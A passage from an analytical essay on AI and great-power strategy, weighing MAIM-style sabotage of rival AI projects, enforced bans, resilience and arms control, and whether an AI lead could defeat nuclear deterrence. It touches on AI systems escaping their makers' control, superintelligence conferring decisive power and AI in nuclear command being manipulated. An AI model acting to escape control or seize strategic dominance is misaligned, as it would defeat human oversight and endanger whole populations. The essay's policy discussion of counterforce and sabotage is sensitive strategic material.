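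The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack brings a devastating nuclear reply. Under MAIM, however, a rival's AI research provokes sabotage before any attack has occurred. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### Whether a government would give the order

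All this assumes that the leader in AI would gain overwhelming power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges that neither the United States nor China would automatically become dominant by building AGI (CNAS, 2026). The owner would still have to apply the system to particular tasks at a competitive cost, and in some cases this might not work. Wildeford and Delaney add that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, and that it could probably steal an American model.

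In a comment under their article, a reader defending MAIM replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that even a short lead can matter if progress accelerates. The reader also counted stealing model weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap. Theft addresses the fear of domination, but it makes an accident more likely by giving a second party a dangerous system.

Chinese leaders may not want to stop an American project. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the 2025 collection by Perry World House and RAND, suggests that they might let the Americans get to AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology themselves. They would then want to keep stealing secrets from American laboratories, which they could not do if they wrecked them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

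Wildeford and Delaney think both governments could miss a decisive development, or be too unsure of it to act. They note that people regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also doubts that states would have enough foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. They also expect norms to change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

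Based on the reply, states seem likely to prepare to sabotage AI projects. But an agency can prepare an attack without a president ever approving it, and a decision to attack would still require the rare combination of beliefs that Burdette and Demelash described.

### Seeing the rival's progress

A state can't respond to a recursion it doesn't know about. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case that a state might not know. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter as much and leave nothing to photograph. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its makers used far less money and infrastructure than American companies did for comparable models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump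 administrations said it had surprised them.

Arnold sees three further difficulties. A breakthrough could be over before analysts understood it. The work is spread over many laboratories and sites, with at least a dozen developers of frontier models in the United States alone. And the target can't tell a spy who is checking its progress from one who is stealing its methods, so the spying itself can start a quarrel. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker.

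Observers might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and take it for a bid for superintelligence, or they might miss a real bid. An invented example shows how hard it is to avoid both mistakes. Suppose that a rival begins a recursion in 5 per cent of years, and that spies detect 90 per cent of these but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project. If it demanded stronger evidence, so that the false alarm rate fell to 1 per cent but half of the recursions were missed, 72 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

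A frightened government has more reason to accept false alarms than to risk missing a real threat. Arnold describes how this could get worse. Each side expects to be attacked if the other thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it concludes that it should attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers who criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, feared the same outcome. They called it "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

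Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes inspections to reduce them. They have a point, since a fearful state could misread its rival even without MAIM. But the inspections have to start early, because until they do, a government that has publicly committed itself to sabotage will find it harder to ignore a doubtful report than one that has made no such commitment would.

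### Agreeing on a red line

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, no single step looks worth a war, and China may never find the moment to act. Mazarr expects thousands of steps and uneven progress, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and well behind in others, so that no threshold ever appears.

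Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They think a rival could recognise this, though they agree that a threat to attack at "AGI" would be useless because the term is too vague. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" work in a similar way.

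But courts decide what is reasonable after hearing both sides, and nobody could do that for a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre. Power grids are also a different case, because a state can easily avoid attacking them, whereas an AI company under commercial pressure would automate a little more of its research every month. At 90 per cent automation it would not have crossed the line, and the remaining work might take very little time. Outsiders would struggle to tell 90 per cent from 100, because the difference lies in what the staff do.

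According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that if the shorter estimate proved right, inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. An earlier line gives more warning, but it also forbids more useful work and applies when there is less evidence that the project is dangerous. A government would have to justify attacking a project that might have remained an ordinary commercial product.

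### Stopping the project for long enough

An attack that halts a project for a month does little against a rival that is a year ahead. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an owner can rebuild a data centre or move its training runs elsewhere. It could also spread training across many sites or put its machines underground, though Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment on that scale is difficult for now. The staff's knowledge and any surviving copies of the weights would shorten the delay.

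The RAND critics don't find the basic threat credible because there are too many targets. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There would be fewer targets if only a few data centres could support a recursion, and the critics seem to have different targets in mind from Hendrycks and Khoja. It looks feasible for a great power to stop one project for some months, but not to cripple a whole country's AI industry.

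If an attack sets the leading project back a year, the attacker may take the lead. The former leader then has the same reason to sabotage the attacker's project, and a stronger grievance. These delays bring stability only if both sides use the time to reach an agreement.

### Deterring a state that would lose its project either way

Deterrence works only if a state does better by giving way than by carrying on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued that halting its own AI development would leave a state essentially as badly off as a successful attack would, since it loses the programme either way. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it altogether. Abecassis also thought sabotage would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

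Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a state and that sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its project. Racing is then worth 2 on average. If stopping voluntarily would leave the state with nothing, it will race unless the project costs more than 2. More reliable sabotage reduces the average gain from racing but never brings it below zero. To deter the state, its rival would have to impose a further penalty or offer it something for stopping.

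Hendrycks and Khoja reply in both ways. Their proposal ties the threat to the most dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so a state could give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI programme. The state in the example would do better not to race if the permitted kind of AI were worth 3 to it. The threat also forces a racing state to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. And if a state raced anyway, refusing inspections would give others clear evidence of its intentions.

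This reply answers the objection when sabotage is likely enough to succeed and states value the programme they are allowed to keep. If sabotage had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project, racing would be worth 5, and the permitted programme, worth 3, would no longer be enough to dissuade a state from racing. The reply also assumes that a state which hardens its project against sabotage is belligerent, but a state that only feared sabotage would do the same.

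### Keeping retaliation limited

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project must expect some response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war. If so, the threat of retaliation would stop them from using sabotage to deter the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as an example of deterrence that worked without precise red lines. But if this vague threat deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

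Mueller thinks nuclear weapons strongly discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but that attacks below some level must carry little or no risk of a nuclear reply. Nobody knows in advance where that level is, including the government that would have to reply. He also notes that attacks subtle enough to hide may do less damage. An attacker may therefore be unable to stop the project without an attack that is harder to hide and more likely to provoke a war.

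The natural way for a state to keep the fight limited after an attack on its AI would be to sabotage the attacker's AI in return. But the threat of this is weak against a state that is losing the race, which might happily lose its own AI if that also meant destroying the leader's more advanced one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker may doubt that it would carry out the threat.

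Wildeford and Delaney also object that attacks on AI projects are harder to attribute than missile launches. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because sabotage deters a project's owner by making failure likely, whoever is responsible. That is true of deterrence, but a victim that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. A government that expects an attack could also mistake an accidental malfunction for one.

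If data centres were placed away from cities, a strike on one would kill fewer people, so the victim would be under less pressure to retaliate severely. The lower death toll would also make the strike easier for a leader to order. Mueller mentions the opposite policy, placing likely targets near civilians to make escalation seem more probable, as one way a state can make its threats of retaliation believable. Remote siting probably makes sense if limited strikes are going to happen anyway, but it could also cause strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

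A government that rejected MAIM could actively resist it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines. The strategy keeps open the chance of a decisive American victory, but if MAIM's premises are right, that chance would also tempt China to attack.

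### Enforcing a ban for everyone's safety

Some people want nobody to build superintelligence, themselves included, and would use force to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued for this in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He called for a worldwide agreement to end large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted some risk of nuclear war in order to stop large training runs.

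MIRI's 2025 proposals, including Barnett and Scher's plan for a worldwide halt, put more weight on agreement between governments. Later that year, Aaron Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track AI chips. As a last resort, members could use cyber operations or military force to disable a dangerous project, even in a country that had not joined, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression.

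The motive for enforcing a ban overlaps with MAIM's, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to stop projects that might escape control. But under MAIM, a state can sabotage its rival's project and continue its own up to the red line. A state enforcing a ban has given up its own project too, so the target does not fall behind the enforcer. If the target also believes that superintelligence would kill its own people, it has no reason to want the project, and persuasion could work where a threat to its relative power would have failed.

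The enforcers would also have a better claim to legitimacy, because they would be applying a rule that they obeyed themselves. The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage under MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotaging it is self-defence. International law gives this argument limited support. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a preventive one usually is not, and attacking a data centre that might produce superintelligence in two years would be preventive, because no attack is imminent. A treaty could settle the matter among its members, but a country that never joined would not have consented to its terms. If that country were a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it could also veto any resolution authorising force against it.

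A ban could lower the risk of escalation by putting most of the powerful states on the same side. A small country that defied them would probably back down, or would be unable to retaliate on a large scale if it didn't. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a worldwide halt as "low," which is plausible in that case but much less so if the holdout is China or the United States. But an enforcer that secretly kept its own AI project, or that the target suspected of keeping one, would look like a rival trying to win.

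People who fear that AI will cause extinction may also accept dangers that others would not. Suppose a strike would halve the chance that a project kills everyone, and that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the original chance of extinction at 50 per cent should then favor the strike unless it is more than 50 per cent likely to cause a nuclear war, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should accept at most a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. Two governments with the same information about a data centre could therefore disagree completely about whether to bomb it, and the one under attack would probably think extinction less likely.

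Hendrycks and Khoja, who advocate MAIM, argue that a halt would need force behind it because wary rivals would not agree to stop unless they could detect and prevent cheating. They see the threat of sabotage as a route to such an agreement. This brings them closer to MIRI than their dispute with Abecassis suggests. But they would let AI development continue until a recursion and rely on threats until inspections are ready, whereas MIRI wants the agreement first, with a limit set well before a recursion.

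### Making attacks less useful

Frelinger and Mueller take the opposite approach in their AGI Rideout strategy, relying on resilience. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry stabilised as each superpower came to rely on forces that could survive an attack. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The strategy is meant to work whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

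Mazarr proposes something similar under the name Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would back this up with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection for society, including infrastructure and computer networks. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace rested on both sides' ability to retaliate, and a standing threat to attack first would have undermined it.

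One advantage of resilience is that a state can start building it without its rival's agreement. Mueller points out that protecting an AI industry gives a country little extra power to attack anyone, so it should alarm rivals less than new missiles would. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a resilient state could lose the race to advanced AI and still take the lead later.

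Defence is also expensive. Mueller notes that a state pays for most defences in advance, while a threat costs little until someone tests it. An attacker can target whichever weak point remains, so partial protection may achieve very little. American AI companies own most of what needs protecting, and they may refuse to accept the resulting loss of efficiency unless they are convinced of the danger.

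The two approaches lead to opposite advice on whether to protect data centres against attack. Frelinger and Mueller think a data centre that can survive an attack removes the temptation to attack it, while Hendrycks and colleagues think it could be a sign that its owner means to build superintelligence where nobody can interfere. Mueller accepts that no state can both protect itself fully and stay vulnerable to reassure its rival. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is so large and belongs to several private firms.

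Which advice is better depends mainly on how suddenly power would shift. If AI's military benefits arrive over many years, as Mazarr expects, a rival has time to build defences, and hardened data centres do little harm. If a recursion could bring a decisive strategic advantage within months, hardening could invite an early strike and would make it more difficult for outsiders to stop a system that had escaped its makers' control. For now, it seems better to plan for the gradual case, because resilience would also be useful in a war over Taiwan or against criminals, while MAIM's benefits depend on a sudden transition that may never come.

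### Negotiating limits that both sides can check

An agreed limit on AI would make sabotage unnecessary if both sides could verify it. In the same collection from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that they probably can't. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's military or economy. To check what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it, and could then exploit any weaknesses or trade secrets. Governments would rather compete than allow such inspections.

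Vaynman and Volpe give up on limiting AI itself and propose keeping AI-equipped weapons distinguishable from civilian products. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos and kept space launchers above ground, so observers could easily tell the two apart. The governments did this for other reasons, but it made arms control easier.

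To get a similar result with AI, leading states and companies would form what Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel". Members might put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run those systems on separate chips and networks, or require them to explain their decisions in a form auditors could check. They would deny military AI technology to countries that didn't comply. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it up to $600 million a year.

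The cartel is a more modest remedy than MAIM or a ban. It could help rivals count each other's AI-guided missiles and drones, which would reduce one source of private information, but it would not stop them from building AGI. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if being first to AGI brought no massive ability to eliminate adversaries, if states gained little by making weapons look civilian, and if the rules exposed no damaging company secrets. MAIM was designed for a situation in which the first condition does not hold.

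Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful about inspection, and cite early work on verifying the location of chips and on using AI to inspect data centres. The disagreement is partly about what the inspector has to find out. Tracking chips reveals much less than examining models, so a cap on the total computing power in one place might escape the dead zone. But a data centre large enough for a recursion may have ordinary customers, so an inspector still couldn't rule out a recursion without knowing what the chips were doing.

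## Weapons analysis: could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state with second-strike capability, the ability to answer any nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own, would have much less to fear from a rival's AI. As long as a lagging state has this capability, the leader in AI can't safely invade it or threaten to overthrow its government, and the lagging state has less reason to bomb the leader's data centres while it still can. If an AI lead could take the capability away, the fears behind MAIM and preventive attack would be well founded.

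### What nuclear weapons protect

In the 2025 collection by Perry World House and RAND, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea is now very hard to invade, and American superiority in warheads, soldiers and money hasn't stopped its nuclear programme. Fearon infers that even a country made vastly richer by AGI couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

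He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and strength mattered most. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one over something it values more, such as its own survival.

An AI leader could still win conflicts over issues its rival cares less about. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that the leader could fight proxy wars with little fear of nuclear retaliation. They doubt that the United States, if it lost the AI race, could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, though it could still deter an invasion of American territory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly",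 which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

To get a strategic monopoly, a state would have to prevent retaliation. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles the enemy fired back.

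### Finding submarines

Missile silos are the easiest targets because they don't move. *Is the Hunt Back On*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, models an American strike on China's silos and concludes that China shouldn't expect any of its current silos to survive. Even if China filled its new silo fields with ready missiles over the next decade, at most two or three missiles would survive. The model doesn't assume any breakthrough in AI. Unless China fired its silo missiles before the American warheads landed, its retaliation would depend mainly on submarines and truck-mounted launchers.

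Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of ships. Winter-Levy points out that the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could help find submarines by picking out faint signals in combined data from thousands of sensors and by directing underwater drones to search continuously. The state that owned the submarines could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

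Forecasts of when missile submarines might become easy to find differ by decades. The ANU School of Cybernetics, in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020), judged that the oceans would probably be transparent by the 2050s, using a model that its makers call inherently subjective. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI improves detection, by interpreting passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Because the improvement is gradual, he thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

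Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a threat could come much sooner. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he expects AI to make known technologies cheap enough to use on a huge scale by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for the wakes that submarines leave on the surface, satellites with lasers would look up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. He acknowledges that the wakes are visible only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather. If Sanchez is right that space-based sensors don't improve detection, launching more of them would achieve little. Winter-Levy concedes that a superintelligence might invent a better sensor, but nobody can say how long that would take.

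An American lead in AI would probably threaten Chinese and Russian missile submarines sooner than a Chinese lead would threaten America's. According to Stefanick (2025), Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect than American ones and stay fairly close to home. Their enemies have less ocean to search, so China and Russia compensate by making it dangerous to hunt submarines in their waters.

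### Tracking mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding missile launchers on land. Winter-Levy describes this as a problem of recognising patterns in a large body of data. American satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can review, and China has driven many of its launchers through Beijing in parades, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. Even if AI couldn't locate a launcher exactly, it could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search or bomb. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* reports that the American military has increased its spending on research into using AI to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere.

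This could also be the quickest route. Filling an ocean with sensors takes years and a rival would notice, but an intelligence agency could install better software with no outward sign. The rival might keep relying on launchers that were no longer hidden.

The countermeasures are cheap, though, and a state doesn't need advanced AI to use them. Crews can hide launchers under netting or in tunnels, move them at night or under cloud, and build decoys. If a state had nine convincing decoys for each of its 100 launchers, an attacker would have to watch, and perhaps destroy, 1,000 vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also blind or shoot down satellites, but this might provoke an attack.

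Edward Geist, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his wider argument that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence hold. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same machine as a possible superweapon, because an attacker could use it to hide its intentions. Both uses seem possible, but the defender has the easier task, because it has to conceal only some of its weapons, while an attacker must see through every deception at once.

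Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime. An attacker who struck without warning would not need to track them, because they would be parked in known places. Both countries could keep some launchers on the road at all times, but this would cost more and create more chances for accidents.

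### Cutting off launch orders

Command bunkers can be as deep as 700 metres, beyond the reach of any strike that AI could help aim, but the networks that connect leaders with their weapons are more exposed. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's interview with Rodriguez treats a cyberattack on these networks as perhaps the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves use old, simple technology and aren't connected to a network, so nobody could hack them directly.

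Nuclear powers already keep much of this equipment separate from outside networks. Fearon thinks they could do so more rigorously and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that cutting communications would disable an arsenal only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact. An attack that exploits a single hidden flaw could be ready much sooner than a fleet of satellites, but the attacker couldn't test it on the real target without revealing it, and the victim might happen to fix the flaw first.

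An attack on warning systems might make leaders hesitate. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a counterstrike, while a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. Hesitation would therefore put missiles in silos at risk, but a submarine at sea could still fire later.

### What a nearly perfect strike would leave

Asia Times, a news site, puts the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads and describes China's as far smaller. The table shows how many warheads would survive a strike that destroyed 95 or 99 per cent of an arsenal of 3,700, or of a hypothetical arsenal of 600. In the last column, the attacker also has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Both numbers are Pimpale's figures for current American missile defence.

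| Warheads before the strike | Share destroyed | Survivors | Survivors that get past 44 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 95% | 185 | about 161 |
| 3,700 | 99% | 37 | about 15 |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | about 10 |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | almost certainly none |

The calculation ignores decoys and assumes that the victim can fire every surviving warhead separately. Even if an attack destroyed 99 per cent of the larger arsenal, the fifteen remaining warheads could destroy several cities, and few governments would accept that risk. The smaller arsenal is much less safe, so a country with a few hundred warheads has more to fear from improvements in AI than the United States does, and has a good reason to build more warheads.

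Percentages also make the attacker's task look easier than it is, because warheads survive in groups. Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, which is 5.4 per cent of 3,700. An attacker that missed one fully loaded submarine would destroy less than 95 per cent of the warheads, even if it destroyed all the others.

If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is still almost 10 per cent. That is more than the 7 per cent chance of retaliation that deterred the owner of an AGI in the earlier example of preventive war. This assumes that the attacks on each submarine succeed or fail independently. If one detection method either worked on all ten or failed on all ten, the chance of any surviving would fall to 1 per cent, but a failure would leave the whole fleet free to retaliate.

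### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence becomes much easier if the first strike goes well. With interceptors that hit 55 per cent of the time, a state facing 185 warheads would have to fire seven interceptors at each, or 1,295 in all, to expect fewer than one warhead to get through. If it faced 37 warheads, it would need five interceptors for each, or 185 in all. If every warhead travelled with nine decoys that the defence couldn't recognise, both interceptor totals would be ten times larger.

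Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Fearon replies that a rival could send hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo.

Pimpale's case depends on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so nobody can afford a complete shield. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, which makes building more of them sensible. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost the same as a missile, and a state that had to fire several interceptors at each missile would still spend more than its rival.

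Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, make even a tenfold cost reduction look difficult. Research and administration account for roughly half to 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of this work for free, their costs would fall to between a third and a half of current levels. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching rockets by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper for the same reason that research does. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Cheaper parts are plausible, but AI would have to change the work of many suppliers first. A state that was far richer than its rival might build the shield without waiting for costs to fall.

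Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. The rival would see thousands of launches during that time, unless the leading state managed to disguise them as something else.

### Whether defenders could keep up

Fearon differs most from Hendrycks and colleagues over inventions that nobody can foresee. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might expose submarines, locate mobile launchers or make a missile shield possible, but they don't examine the countermeasures to each. They mainly argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, so its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

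Fearon objects that no policy makes sense if we may assume that an AI has any ability physics permits. Even racing to get such an AI would be pointless, because nobody could trust their own government with it. He asks instead what a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing coins in private. It couldn't rehearse a first strike, which needs thousands of pieces of equipment to work together on the first attempt. Fearon doubts that it could even estimate its chance of success.

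Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They think humans asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to call deterrence permanently safe. It is less useful to an attacker, because the person ordering the strike would have the same limited understanding. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country on a claim that no human could check.

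Goldstein and Salib take a position between the two. They say the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change the world, and the next most common is to assume a godlike AI that can do anything. They think nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant to AI, but they aren't sure. This uncertainty leads them to a different conclusion from people who want to win the race. They argue that if deterrence survives AGI, the winner won't rule the world, and that if it doesn't, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins, because the losers will take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate.

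The outcome may depend on timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into usable weapons with how fast threatened states adapt. If the weapons come faster, an arsenal could be temporarily vulnerable, even if countermeasures would have worked a few years later. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, goes further and argues that a nuclear deterrent protects a state only temporarily if it lacks a comparable AI industry, because the leader will eventually out-innovate it.

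That may be true over several decades. Over a few years, the laggard has an advantage because many of its countermeasures are simple, while the attacker needs all its complicated systems to work on the same day. The leader would also have to test new equipment, train people to use it and change military plans without alarming its rival, and a sudden advance in AI wouldn't remove those delays. Large, well-dispersed arsenals will probably deter an AI leader well into the 2030s, but small ones will probably do so only if their owners keep improving them.

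### When fear of losing the deterrent is enough

Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that governments will act on what they believe about AI. A first strike that would fail can therefore still cause trouble if its intended victim expects it to succeed.

A frightened government might move its submarines and launchers out of their bases to make them harder to destroy, but the enemy could mistake this for preparation to attack. The government might also adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. This protects missiles in silos but makes false alarms, of which there have been several, far more dangerous. Pimpale expects worried states also to build more weapons, threaten each other's satellites, and treat the leader's AI and chip industries as targets. States could start doing all this before any rival had the ability they feared.

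Fear could also change who can order a launch. As far as the public knows, only the president can order one in the United States. Goldstein and Salib point out that an assassination could therefore delay retaliation until it was clear who was in charge. If AI-guided drones made assassination easier, the government might give launch authority to more people. Other states might build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a code to stop them.

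These arrangements make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of a war that nobody chose. Suppose ten commanders can each launch, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or without permission. The chance of at least one such launch within ten years is about 9.5 per cent. A government would accept that risk only if it thought a disarming attack quite likely.

Analysts disagree about whether any government would let an AI decide to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that none is likely to. It argues that the danger is human leaders becoming more likely to choose war because of arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Several countries have given assurances that humans will stay in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control. They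 add that an enemy might manipulate the AI, and that leaders might trust its judgement too much in a crisis.

The assurances are also vague. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or accountability. A president with five minutes to approve an AI's recommendation and no other source of information would count as a human in the loop.

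Fearon thinks a leader who believed a disarming strike would work probably wouldn't launch one outside a crisis, since few political goals would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. A state that expected to lose its arsenal in the first hour would then have a reason to use it first. Striking first would invite the state's own destruction, so it makes sense only if its leaders are almost sure that an attack is coming. Short warning times and unreliable data would make it easier for them to become sure of an attack that isn't coming.

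### Evidence that governments are worried

Nuclear powers have long spent heavily to protect their deterrents. According to Fearon, worries about American missile defence, and about America's withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, appear to have contributed to Russia's decision to develop weapons such as Poseidon. Russia developed them even though the present American system could stop only a small fraction of its missiles. Peter Wood and other analysts cited by Asia Times explain that China turned to road-mobile missiles because its early silo missiles were few and vulnerable.

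These decisions support Fearon's view that threatened states find countermeasures, and they show that a government may respond to a weapon years before it works. But they were responses to missiles and interceptors, and don't show that Moscow or Beijing expects AGI to defeat its deterrent.

American programmes could encourage that expectation. Besides the research on tracking launchers, the United States is pursuing the Golden Dome missile shield and a group of radar satellites, with the first satellite launch planned for 2028. Pimpale cites both as early versions of what an attacker would need. A Chinese planner could reach the same conclusion, whatever the American government intended.

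Some people in China seem to want others to worry. *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines*, published by DW in September 2025, reported on a Chinese study of an AI system for hunting submarines and suggested that it might be psychological warfare. Chinese articles, possibly with official approval, claimed that such a system would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Asia Times warned that the claims came with significant caveats. Even if the 5 per cent figure were right and each submarine's fate were independent, a fleet of ten would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping at least one submarine, which could carry up to 200 warheads.

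## Experiments and arguments on disagreement about what an AI says

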